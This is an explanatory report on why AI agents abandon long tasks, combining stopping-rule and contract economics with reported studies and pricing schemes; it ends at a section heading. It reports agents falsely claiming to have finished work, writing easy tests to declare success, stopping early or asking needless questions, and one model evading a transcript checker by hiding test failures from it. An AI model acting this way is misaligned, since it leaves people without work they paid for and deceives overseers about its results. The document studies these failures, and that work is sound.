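# Why AI agents abandon hard tasks when quitting pays, and how incentives can be changed

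## What counts as abandoning a task

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as repairing a program or working through a stack of documents, often with nobody watching. Sometimes an agent stops before finishing a task, although nothing has forced it to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described one such case to Fortune magazine in July 2026. A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, point out any problems and repair those it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 (Nolan, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, 2026).

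The story is a second-hand account of one user's experience, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured similar behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing a billing service for security holes. They then checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent had read even one line. Even so, in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding and warn against applying the rate to other kinds of work, but Russell's case was clearly not isolated.

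### How an agent run works

In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell described an agent as something that "acts on the basis of whatever it has perceived". A language-model agent perceives mostly text, such as the instruction, the contents of a file, or the output of a command. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, supplies that text. It sends the instruction to the model, the model writes back a request (to open file 12, say), and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or calls a "finish" tool, or until the harness stops it at some limit. A run is the whole process from the instruction to the end.

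In Russell's case, Claude Code was the harness and Claude was the model inside it. Either can affect when a run ends. Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models, each in its maker's harness, because harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and control logic.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, gives that model's price as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If each of the 80 files had held 2,000 tokens, reading all of them once would cost 80 cents, and reading 11 would cost 11 cents. Real bills are higher because a harness typically resends earlier material to the model at every step. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, and the average cost of a run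 ranged from 20 cents to $5.46, depending on the model.

The party that wants a task done may not be the one that pays for the agent's computation. The principal wants the task done and benefits from it. The operator runs the agent and pays for its computation. A programmer who uses a coding agent on a pay-per-token account is both. A firm that sells agent-written reports at a fixed fee is only the operator, and every extra token reduces its profit.

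A model's closest equivalent to money is its training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grading procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Calling quitting "rational" therefore means that the reward scheme gives a higher reward or a smaller penalty for stopping early than for continuing. It does not imply that the model calculates or wants anything.

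### The definition and its four forms

An agent abandons a task when it stops before the task is done, although it could still do more. This definition does not depend on the agent's intent. To tell whether an agent has abandoned a task, an observer needs the instruction, the record of the run and some knowledge of what else the agent could have tried.

Existing definitions come close to this one but draw the line in different places. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) writes premature termination as a formula:

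¬goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

Here H is the history of the conversation, endReq(H) stands for the conditions that the history sets for a proper ending, and goalMet tests the last output against those conditions. The formula has no term for whether the agent could have continued, so on its own it would also include a run that the harness cut off. The same framework defines the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps working after giving its final answer. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents build whole software repositories, instead counts a run as terminated early if the agent calls finish within 100 turns. By that count, Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of tasks. A turn count is easy to apply, but it would also include an agent that properly finished in 80 turns. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses the term agentic "laziness", which it defines broadly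 enough to include incomplete answers and cutting corners as well as stopping too soon.

Abandonment takes four forms, and they differ mainly in what the principal finds out.

An agent may state openly that it is stopping. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined the wording of failed runs on two sets of test tasks and found that one model used phrases such as "formally declaring" and "officially give up". Another model, in its few abandoned runs, used neutral words like "session" and "exit". The paper interprets the first model's language as a sign of frustration and lost confidence, but the wording is better evidence that the agent announced it was stopping, which is the most useful thing a quitting agent can do for its principal.

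The agent may also stop silently and hand over partial work. In BABA-Bench, 1,053 of 1,974 runs failed to reach all the required outcomes, and 744 of those ended because the agent called finish with required work still open. Only 3% of these early finishes contained no operation at all. Whether a stop counts as silent depends on the agent's closing summary, which can be hard to classify. Two reviewers who labelled the summaries without knowing how the runs had gone reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, which is moderate agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

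False completion is abandonment reported as success, as in the 80-file case. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), uses the related term "false success" for any mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents designed to signal completion explicitly. In one coding session from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent edited a form and its server code, checked that the program still built, and announced "All changes are in place" when part of the request was unfinished.

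The file-review experiment allows a rough comparison of these forms. Among the 774 runs that left a file unread, the agent falsely claimed a full review in 52.8%, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The principal would therefore have wrongly believed the review was complete in about 80% of these runs.

Last, the agent may hand the work back by asking for permission it doesn't need or declaring the rest out of scope. In NL2Repo-Bench, GPT-5 tended to halt with questions like "I have set up the structure, should I proceed?" Pilot users of Claude Opus 4.8 told Anthropic that the model stopped early, asked unnecessary follow-up questions, and kept telling them to go to bed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which qwen3.7-max was given a research project to carry out from hypothesis to tested result. After four turns and about 65 seconds,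 it had sketched a hypothesis but written no experiment code, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction." In that run the agent also openly stated that it was stopping, so the forms can overlap. Handing back is the hardest form to judge from outside, because some questions do need the principal's answer.

### Similar behaviour that is not abandonment

An agent that keeps trying and fails has not abandoned the task. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks so that agents had to back out of a dead end and try again. For five of six text-based agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 2.4 steps on average, which suggests the agents were trying to recover.

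However, an agent can be unable to finish a task and also abandon it in the same run. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. They conclude that agents fail to finish mainly because they do not find the route. When the agents stopped early, they still abandoned the task, since they had actions left and a route existed. But they may often have stopped because they had run out of ideas, and a larger reward for finishing would not obviously give them new ones.

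Running out of budget is easier to separate from abandonment if the harness logs how each run ended. BABA-Bench allows 150 actions per run, and 219 of the incomplete runs hit that limit. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 46 steps on average, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. A higher limit might help Inkling but would probably do nothing for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

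An agent that refuses a task on ethical grounds does so because of what the task is, regardless of its length. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined three of the five file-review jobs outright because they triggered its security safeguards, and Smyth and colleagues left those runs out of their count. Refusals can be mistaken, and Anthropic uses "overrefusal" for declining requests that are unlikely, on balance, to cause harm. But even a mistaken refusal is a judgement about harm, and the model would probably refuse a shorter version of the same job too.

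Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability, for instance to appear less capable in a safety test. Calling a run sandbagging makes a claim about the agent's purpose, which the definition of abandonment avoids. An agent can also abandon tasks without sandbagging. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found no instance of sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.8, although pilot users complained that the model stopped early.

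A workaround satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Anthropic describes one instance in which a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent Opus 4.8 back to work whenever it found failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this check and reasoned that the verdict was wrong. It then set out to avoid the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the section the checker read. An agent that simply stops does not interfere with the check. Fu makes the same distinction in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, drawing on experience training such agents. The agents Fu describes guessed what the grader would look at, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, and declared the task done once those passed. They did not rewrite tests or hard-code the expected answers.

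### Borderline cases

An agent can always spend more tokens on a task, even an impossible one, so "further effort is still possible" has to mean effort that could bring the task closer to done. When a task is impossible, the only useful effort left is to tell the principal so, and an agent that does so has not abandoned the task. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed impossible tasks, in one example a request to modify code that did not exist. Such a claim is false completion, because the agent could still have reported the problem.

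During a run, a hard task can look the same as an impossible one. Good experiments check beforehand that their tasks are possible. A checking program has completed every BABA-Bench case using only the tools and information an agent would have, and Smyth and colleagues confirmed that each set of files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Tasks outside the laboratory seldom come with such a guarantee, and when an agent is right to give up is a separate question.

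An agent that stops one step before its limit has, strictly, abandoned the task. Whether this matters depends on what the last step could have achieved. If the harness cuts a run off without a final report, the best use of the last step is to write one. During training, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 precise information about how much of its 200,000-token context window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and persist when the limit was far off. BABA-Bench lets an agent call finish once even after its actions have run out, so an agent gains nothing there by saving a step. The number of unused steps is therefore a better measure than a yes or no, because leaving 100 of 150 actions unused is much more serious than leaving one.

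The third case is an agent that finishes an easier task than the one it was given. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes an agent that had to remove layout warnings from a document by replacing words with synonyms from a supplied list. The agent used whatever shorter words would fit, saw the warning count fall to zero, and said it had kept to the list. Using the list was part of the task, so the agent did not complete the task, and its claim to have kept to the list makes this a false completion.

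Cases are less clear when the missing part is a condition buried in the code. In a database job from the study of coding agents' work reports, the agent had to create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent said all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes whenever a key already had a certain form. This could well be an ordinary bug. It meets the definition because the work was unfinished and the agent could have continued, but nothing about it suggests that the agent was saving effort.

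The definition also doesn't require that the agent had any sign of trouble. In one of the altered web tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that the return had succeeded, and ended the run at step 5 without checking the order, although the return had not gone through. This fits the wording of the definition, but it is very weak evidence about incentives, except perhaps that one more check would have taken some effort.

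### Three meanings of "why did it quit?"

Cases like these show why the cause of quitting should be treated separately from the behaviour. "Why did it quit?" can be a question about what the scheme rewards, what training instilled in the model, or what the model represents internally during the run, and the answers may not agree.

Prices, contracts and grading rules are enough to work out what the scheme rewards, without looking at the model. The research agent that stopped after four turns received a reward of 0.0 from the benchmark. Quitting gained it nothing there, so something else must explain why it stopped, quite possibly its training.

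What models learned in training depends on what was rewarded. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured long answers, which raised costs, so developers pushed models towards brevity, sometimes so far that the models did less than users had asked. Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing report of it, and so rewarded both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their experiment tests neither explanation. Experiments that change the payoff but keep the task the same come closer to an answer.

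The record of a run is often not enough to determine what the model represents internally while it works. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied ten models acting in simulated physical environments and found that 65% to 88% of their false reports of success came when they had made no progress on the task. Models could produce this pattern by badly misjudging their situation or by reporting "done" by default. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity directly, can provide further evidence. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to describe an image that was not there, it invented a description while an internal feature associated with missing attachments was active. The public evidence on early stopping itself is thinner. Another Anthropic model reviewed the company's assessment of Opus 4.8 and referred to internal findings that Opus 4.8 stopped early, presented this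 as a principled limitation, and showed signs of awareness that it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

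## When quitting pays more than finishing

Suppose an operator runs an agent on a task that pays only on completion. The agent has tried and failed, and it could try again. Another attempt is worth making only if

q × R > c + v

q is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, R is the reward for finishing the task, and c is the cost of one attempt. v is what the agent would get by quitting but forgoes by trying again. Below, "the agent stops" means "the scheme rewards stopping".

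The value of v depends on what else the operator could do with the same computation. If an easier task is waiting and the operator has a fixed budget, every further attempt at the hard task reduces what the operator can earn from the easy one. An operator that can run both tasks at once gives up nothing, so v is zero. The same hard task can therefore be worth finishing for one operator but not for another.

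Quitting may also mean handing the problem to a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask. In one numerical case, each search has a cost of 0.1, and the best policy is the one that minimises total cost, including the person's time. If an interruption has a cost of 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits for the answer. At a cost of 8 it should ask after three failed searches, and at 60, after six. An operator that doesn't pay for the principal's time would treat an interruption as free, which is one way an agent could come to ask the needless questions described earlier.

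### How failures lower the odds

The chance q falls as failures accumulate, because each failure is evidence that the task can't be done. If 50 of 100 tasks that look alike are solvable, and an attempt at a solvable task succeeds one time in five, the first round of attempts finishes 10 tasks. Of the 90 left, 40 (44%) are solvable. The second round finishes 8 more, and 32 of the remaining 82 (39%) are solvable. Impossible tasks make up a growing share of those left, even though no task has become harder.

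In general, let p be the initial belief that the task is solvable and s the chance that one attempt at a solvable task succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the belief after n failures is

p(1 − s)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − s)ⁿ)

and q is s times this belief. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for an agent's searches. Economists had already applied it to people. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a principal who hires someone to work on a project that may turn out to be impossible. Slides on the same model by Halac, Kartik and Liu (2013) give the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, when nobody knows at the outset whether that is possible in the time.

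As expected, coding agents gain less from retrying than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites published results for an agent called USEagent, which solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts. Five independent attempts, each with a 33.2% chance, would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes the gap to some tasks being much harder than others. The formula above reproduces both of USEagent's figures if about half the tasks are solvable and an attempt at a solvable one succeeds two times in three. The chance of success would then be 33% on the first attempt, 17% after one failure and 7% after two. However, two unknowns are easy to fit to two figures, so this illustrates the formula without testing it.

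Real tasks don't divide into solvable and impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average success rate on some sets of problems improves slowly with more attempts, following a power law, exactly when the success rates of individual problems are spread in a particular way, with a substantial share close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a similar law for the share of problems still unsolved after many attempts. With such a spread, the chance of success after n failures falls roughly as 1/n, which is slower in the long run than in the two-type formula. Persistence would then be somewhat more worthwhile than that formula implies.

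Failures may also lower q directly. An agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in one attempt and 81.2% in three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. In Yang's model, the whole shortfall comes from failed work that stays in the context window and misleads the next attempt, and the chance of success drops from 76% to an estimated 11% after a failure. But differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same figures on their own, as Yang accepts they did for USEagent, and the model fits closely because Yang adjusted one unknown to match one figure. If old failures do mislead the agent, the harness can restore its chance of success by clearing the context before a retry, but this won't help with an impossible task.

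### A worked example

Suppose an operator receives $12 for finishing a task, each attempt costs $1, and quitting yields nothing. The task has a 0.5 probability of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. The table shows the average value of the next attempt to the operator and to a principal that values the finished task at $40.

| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected value at $12 | Expected value at $40 |
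|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.0% | $1.20 | $4.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 8.9% | $1.07 | $3.56 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 7.8% | $0.94 | $3.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.9% | $0.59 | $1.97 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 2.9% | $0.34 | $1.15 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 2.4% | $0.28 | $0.95 |

When success pays $12, an attempt breaks even at a belief of 1/(0.2 × 12), or 0.417. The belief is above this threshold after one failure and below it after two, so the agent makes two attempts and stops. The operator's average profit per task is 20 cents if it allows one attempt, 26 cents if it allows two and 21 cents if it allows three. If it allowed nine, it would lose an average of $1.47 per task.

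A principal who values completion at $40 and counts the same costs has a break-even belief of 0.125 and would want nine attempts. On a solvable task, two attempts succeed 36% of the time and nine succeed 87%. The average gain per task, counting $40 for each completion and subtracting the cost of all attempts, is $5.30 with two attempts and $10.65 with nine. The operator's best choice of two attempts therefore gives up about half of the possible gain.

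Nine attempts is the right number only for a principal that counts their cost. A principal that pays only for success would gain from every further attempt, however unlikely to succeed, and would never want the agent to stop. Nine is the fairer comparison because it is the best number for the operator and the principal together.

Halac and colleagues derive a direct formula for the number of attempts. In the notation used here, it is

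1 + ln[c(1 − p) / (p(sR − c))] / ln(1 − s)

rounded down to a whole number. It gives 2.5 at $12 and 9.7 at $40, which again means two attempts and nine.

Their formula also implies that a more able agent may be right to stop sooner. At $12, raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the best number of attempts from two to three. Raising it to 0.9 reduces the number to one, because a single failure by such a capable agent is strong evidence that the task is impossible. So a short run by a strong model doesn't by itself show that the model gave up too easily.

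Even a small gain from quitting can make a hard task not worth attempting. If the same computation could earn 10 cents after costs on an easier task, the hard task is worth only one attempt, and if it could earn more than 20 cents, the hard task isn't worth starting. False completion can have the same effect. Suppose the principal accepts one false report in five and doesn't punish the rest, so that a false report is worth $2.40 on average. The agent gives up this payoff only if its next attempt succeeds, which adds an average of 24 cents to the $1 cost of the first attempt. The total of $1.24 is more than the $1.20 the attempt is worth, so the agent does better by claiming success without trying.

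### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The calculation compares stopping with making just one more attempt. Looking one attempt ahead is enough in this example because each failure lowers the agent's belief that it can succeed. Once the next attempt has a negative expected payoff, every later attempt does too, so no later attempt can make up for the loss.

A stopping problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever happens. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a limited number of stages. The result extends to an unlimited number of stages under further conditions, which hold here because continuing can never gain more than $12 and every attempt costs $1.

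Agent tasks often lack this property. A failed attempt may produce an error message that shows where the fault is, which raises q. Other tasks need several steps before success is possible. The chapter includes a simple case in which stopping now gives a reward of 1, stopping after one more step gives 0, and stopping after two more gives 2. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops immediately and misses the larger reward.

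An all-or-nothing reward can easily make quitting pay more than finishing. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), an agent buys tools one at a time, and in one version the result has value only if the agent ends up with every tool the task requires. Another tool is worth buying if it raises the expected value by at least its cost. In this version, the tool's contribution depends on the chance that it completes the set, which may be far smaller than the chance that it is useful. If two tools are missing, the next one is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops.

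### Paying for effort in tokens

The same problem arises when an agent must read a large body of code before it can repair anything. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give a model that covers such cases, with effort measured in tokens rather than attempts. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens x to spend. The principal sees only the quality of the output and pays the agent a share α of its value. For a given language model, quality is

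M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest quality the model can reach and k sets how quickly extra tokens bring it there. The agent's payoff is αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx, where c is now the cost of a token relative to the value of one point of quality.

The first token adds about Mk to quality, so it earns the agent αMk. If that is less than c, the first token loses money, and so does every later one, because each adds less than the one before. The agent therefore spends nothing at all unless its share exceeds

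c / (Mk)

which Sreenivas and Larson call the activation threshold. Above it, the best number of tokens is (1/k) ln(α / threshold), which rises with the share, but ever more slowly.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, typically spend some tokens before their accuracy rises above zero. If this initial outlay is b tokens, the agent must recover a fixed cost of cb, and at the activation threshold it would make a loss. The lowest share at which it breaks even, the participation threshold, is z times the activation threshold, where z solves

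z − 1 − ln z = kb

When kb = 1, z is about 3.1, so the principal must offer roughly three times the share that would otherwise be enough to get the agent to start.

Sreenivas and Larson estimated M, k and b for six small open-weight models on 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro. The curves fit closely, with R² between 0.983 and 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). The ceiling M ranged from 50% to 92% accuracy on MATH and from 22% to 68% on MMLU-Pro. The initial outlay b ranged from 134 to 1,009 tokens. The product of the fitted k and b ranged from 0.59 to 1.02, so for these models the outlay raises the required share by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.2.

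A slightly worse contract can remove all of an agent's effort at once. At the token price that Sreenivas and Larson use, one of the models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, has an activation threshold on MATH at a share of about 8%, but it breaks even only at nearly a quarter. Just below the break-even share, the agent uses no tokens, while just above it, the best choice is about 2,300 tokens, enough to answer just under half the questions.

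These estimates have limits. Sreenivas and Larson let each model answer every question once and took accuracy at x tokens to be the share of questions it had answered correctly within x. The curve reflects how long the answers were across a mix of easy and hard questions, whereas a decision to stop depends on how much additional tokens would improve the answer to one particular question. They also set the token prices themselves, in most cases to give the agent a reason to switch between a cheaper and a more expensive model. Finally, the exam questions took a few thousand tokens, while a day of programming could take many more before any visible progress, or almost none if the task divides into small parts.

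They also tested whether a learning program would learn the predicted behaviour by trial and error. On MATH, it learned to switch to the more expensive model at shares typically within 10 to 15% of those predicted. But the program's inputs took the same mathematical form as the theory, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for how language models behave.

A smaller trial had language models make the decision. Three larger models, including Gemma 4 31B, each received the prices, the share on offer and the results of their last 20 decisions, with instructions to maximise profit. All three used fewer tokens than would have maximised profit. Sreenivas and Larson call this result preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models on MATH, but it suggests that a language model may put in too little effort even when judged by the payoff it was told to maximise.

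In this model, an agent may refuse to start a task, but once it starts, it has no reason to quit before the first useful result. It can't recover the tokens it has already used, and the number it still needs to reach that result keeps falling. If it quits midway, something else must be the cause, such as a falling chance of success or a distorted view of how much work remains.

### Why "rational" means locally rational

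Every calculation so far finds the best choice at a single moment for the party whose payoff the scheme sets. An operator that hopes for more work from the same principal has more at stake than the $12. If finishing the task also brings future business worth F, the pay in the stopping condition becomes R + F. In the example, the operator would allow all nine attempts only if F were at least about $22.80. *Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022) models teams working on projects that may be infeasible and finds that the principal prefers rewarding agents with better future contracts or assignments to paying them bonuses.

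But an operator's reputation depends on what the principal can see. In most of the file-review runs that left files unread, the principal would not have known. Those runs would not have hurt the operator's reputation, at least for a while, but the runs in which the agent admitted the gap would have. Repeated dealings can therefore favour false completion over an honest stop. They can also damage the reputations of operators who attempt impossible tasks. In the example, 57 of every 100 tasks remain unfinished even after nine attempts, and 50 of those are impossible.

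"Locally" matters in another way when an agent's own view of the costs shifts during the task. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study agents that weigh immediate costs more heavily than future ones, as people often do when they join a gym and then stop going. They represent a task as a network of steps, each with a cost, and a reward at the end. The agent counts the cost of its next step in full but multiplies all later costs, and the reward, by a factor β below 1. It quits when

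cost of next step + β × cost of remaining steps > β × reward

In their example, a task has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and a reward worth 7 units. The agent has β = 1/2, so it halves future effort and rewards. At the start, the task seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 units and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the agent begins. After the first step, the second counts in full at 4 units while the reward still seems worth only 3.5, so the agent quits. It ends with a net loss of 1, whereas finishing would have given it a net gain of 2.

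The task did not change between the two decisions, and the agent learned nothing new. This distinguishes Kleinberg and Oren's case from the $12 example, in which the agent stops because it has learned from its failures. The record of a run may help to tell the two apart. An agent that responds to falling odds will already have failed, whereas one that overweights immediate costs may quit just before the most expensive step without having failed at anything.

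In a second example, a student must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project costs 1, a week with one costs 4 and a week with both costs 9. The reward for passing is 16, and β is again 1/2. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she postpones both. In the last week, the two projects cost 9 and the reward seems worth 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, she finishes, although the reward is the same and she has fewer options.

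An intermediate deadline is easy to find in a three-week course but much harder to find in a large task. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved that choosing which options to remove so that the agent finishes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They proved that finding the smallest total of intermediate rewards that would keep the agent going is also NP-hard.

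Kleinberg and Oren wrote about present bias in people. An operator's staff could well share this bias, for instance when they must pay for an expensive step today and the fee arrives next month. It is less clear whether a trained model can have it, and an agent stopping midway is not enough to show that it does.

### The objection that a model bears no costs

A language model doesn't pay for its tokens, so a stopping condition written in dollars has little bearing on what it does during a run. An agent that stops after two attempts need not have compared $0.94 with $1.

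The costs still fall on someone who can influence the agent. An operator can choose a cheaper model, lower its effort setting, ask for brevity in the prompt or set the harness to allow only two attempts. An agent stopped by that limit has, strictly speaking, run out of budget rather than abandoned the task, but the principal is left with the same unfinished work. Which operators have a reason to do these things depends on how pricing schemes divide the costs.

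Training can also penalize effort. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes a method for shortening the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Its objective includes a penalty per token, equal to the gain in confidence needed to justify one more token. The method compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and then stopping at the best point, much as the operator does in the $12 example. A simpler rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence can do far worse because it ignores how much further reasoning would help.

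*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small added component to decide when an agent has reasoned enough to act. The component earns a reward if the action chosen at that point matches the one that full reasoning would have produced. Instead of subtracting a penalty for longer reasoning, the method shrinks this reward by a constant factor at each checkpoint. If that factor were 0.9, waiting for one more checkpoint would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a match by more than a ninth, for example from 60% to 67%. Because the factor is constant, the discount doesn't produce the midway change of mind that Kleinberg and Oren describe.

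Both methods control how long a model reasons before it answers or acts, which is narrower than whether an agent gives up on a task. They show that training can penalize a model for effort, but not whether such penalties cause it to abandon tasks.

Training may teach a model when to give up, but that stopping point may not suit the price of the task. A model that learned to stop after two failures might do so on both a $12 task and a $40 task, because the run contains no information about the price. An operator who is paid more for a task would then see no extra effort until they changed the prompt, the settings or the model.

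## Payment schemes that reward dropping hard work

Whether quitting is profitable depends largely on who pays for computing and what triggers payment. Suppose an operator runs an agent that answers customers' questions for a client firm. Each attempt at an easy case costs $0.20 in computing and succeeds 90% of the time, while each attempt at a hard case costs $0.80 and succeeds 30% of the time. Each resolved case saves the client $6 of staff time. An attempt at a hard case saves $1.80 on average and costs $0.80, so it is worth $1.00 to the operator and the client together. By the same calculation, an attempt at an easy case is worth $5.20.

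Both kinds of case are worth attempting, but most payment schemes give the operator a reason to drop at least one kind. The table shows what the operator gains on average by attempting a case instead of quitting at once. It assumes a 25% markup on computing under per-token pay and $1 for each resolved case or bounty.

| Scheme | Who bears the computing cost | Gain from trying an easy case | Gain from trying a hard case |
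|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | The client, through the bill | +$0.05 | +$0.20 |
| Flat subscription | The operator | −$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Per request | The operator | −$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Per resolved case | The operator | +$0.70 | −$0.50 |
| Bounty | The agent's own funds | +$0.70 | −$0.50 |

### Pay per token

Under per-token pay, the operator earns a margin on every token and stops earning when the agent quits. The operator earns more on hard cases than on easy ones because they use more tokens, whether or not the agent resolves them. But Sreenivas and Larson note that an agent paid this way has a reason to write at length, overthink simple problems and use a cheaper model without telling the client.

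Switching to a cheaper model can be far more profitable than padding. In the hard case, the client pays $1.00 for $0.80 of computing. If the operator used a model that produced the same number of tokens at a quarter of the cost, its profit would rise from $0.20 to $0.80 and the bill would stay the same. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) call this moral hazard in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, using the economists' term for when one party can cut corners because the other can't see what it does. The client may end up with the same unfinished task as if the agent had quit, but pay more.

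Clients also can't easily detect a substituted model from its responses alone, according to an audit study cited in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026).

One advantage of per-token pay for hard work is that the client can decide when to stop. An attempt at the hard case costs the client $1.00 and saves it $1.80 on average, so the client would want the agent to try. But this only works if the client can tell what the agent is using the tokens for.

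### Flat fees and pay per request

With a flat subscription, the operator receives the same amount however much work the agent does, and the cost of every token comes out of the operator's profit. The operator saves $0.80 when the agent quits a hard case and $0.20 when it quits an easy one, so the scheme rewards dropping both.

The risk that the client cancels discourages the operator from dropping cases, but it protects easy cases much better than hard ones. An easy case is worth trying if resolving it brings in at least about 22 cents of future business, while a hard case has to bring in at least $2.67. An operator that cares about its reputation may therefore still drop the hard cases.

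Software firms often charge per seat, meaning a flat fee for each employee who uses the product. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Aisling O'Reilly, head of pricing at the customer-service software company Intercom, explains that this would not suit an agent that replaces staff, because a client with 1,000 customer-service employees might eventually need only 200 seats. The seller would then lose revenue because its agent worked well.

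Pay per request has the same effect on effort as a flat fee, because the operator earns its money when the request arrives. It also gives the operator a reason to split the work up. If every reply from the client counts as a new request, an agent that stops to ask "should I proceed?" earns its operator another fee. Billing by the conversation removes that gain. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* suggests charging this way for greeting customers and routing them to the right place, which seems reasonable because such conversations contain little hard work to drop.

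### Pay per resolved case

Paying only for results is meant to solve these problems, but it does so only for easy cases. At $1 per resolved case, an easy case brings in $0.90 on average and costs $0.20, so the operator makes $0.70. A hard case brings in $0.30 on average and costs $0.80, so the operator loses $0.50. Handing a hard case to the client's staff costs the operator nothing, so the scheme rewards handing it over at once.

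If 20 of every 100 cases are hard, the operator makes $46 by attempting all 100 and $56 by handing over the hard ones. When the operator hands them over, the agent resolves six fewer cases, each of which would have saved the client $6 for a payment of $1, so the client loses $30 and the two together are $20 worse off.

The calculation leaves out any harm from failed attempts. If failures annoy customers, trying a hard case is worthwhile overall only if the harm is less than about $1.43 per failure. Quitting also pays only if the operator recognises hard cases early. Once it has spent $0.50 on one, only $0.30 of the cost remains, and if the chance of success is still 30%, quitting no longer pays.

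Over a longer period, the same payment gives the seller a reason to improve its agent. In the example, hard cases become profitable once an attempt costs less than $0.30 or succeeds more than 80% of the time. O'Reilly says Intercom now carries much of the risk of poor performance and the whole company is focused on raising the share of conversations its agent resolves. This incentive to improve is probably the best argument for outcome pay. But a seller that wants more resolutions will look first for the cheapest ones to add, which may leave the hardest cases until last.

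### What real sellers count as resolved

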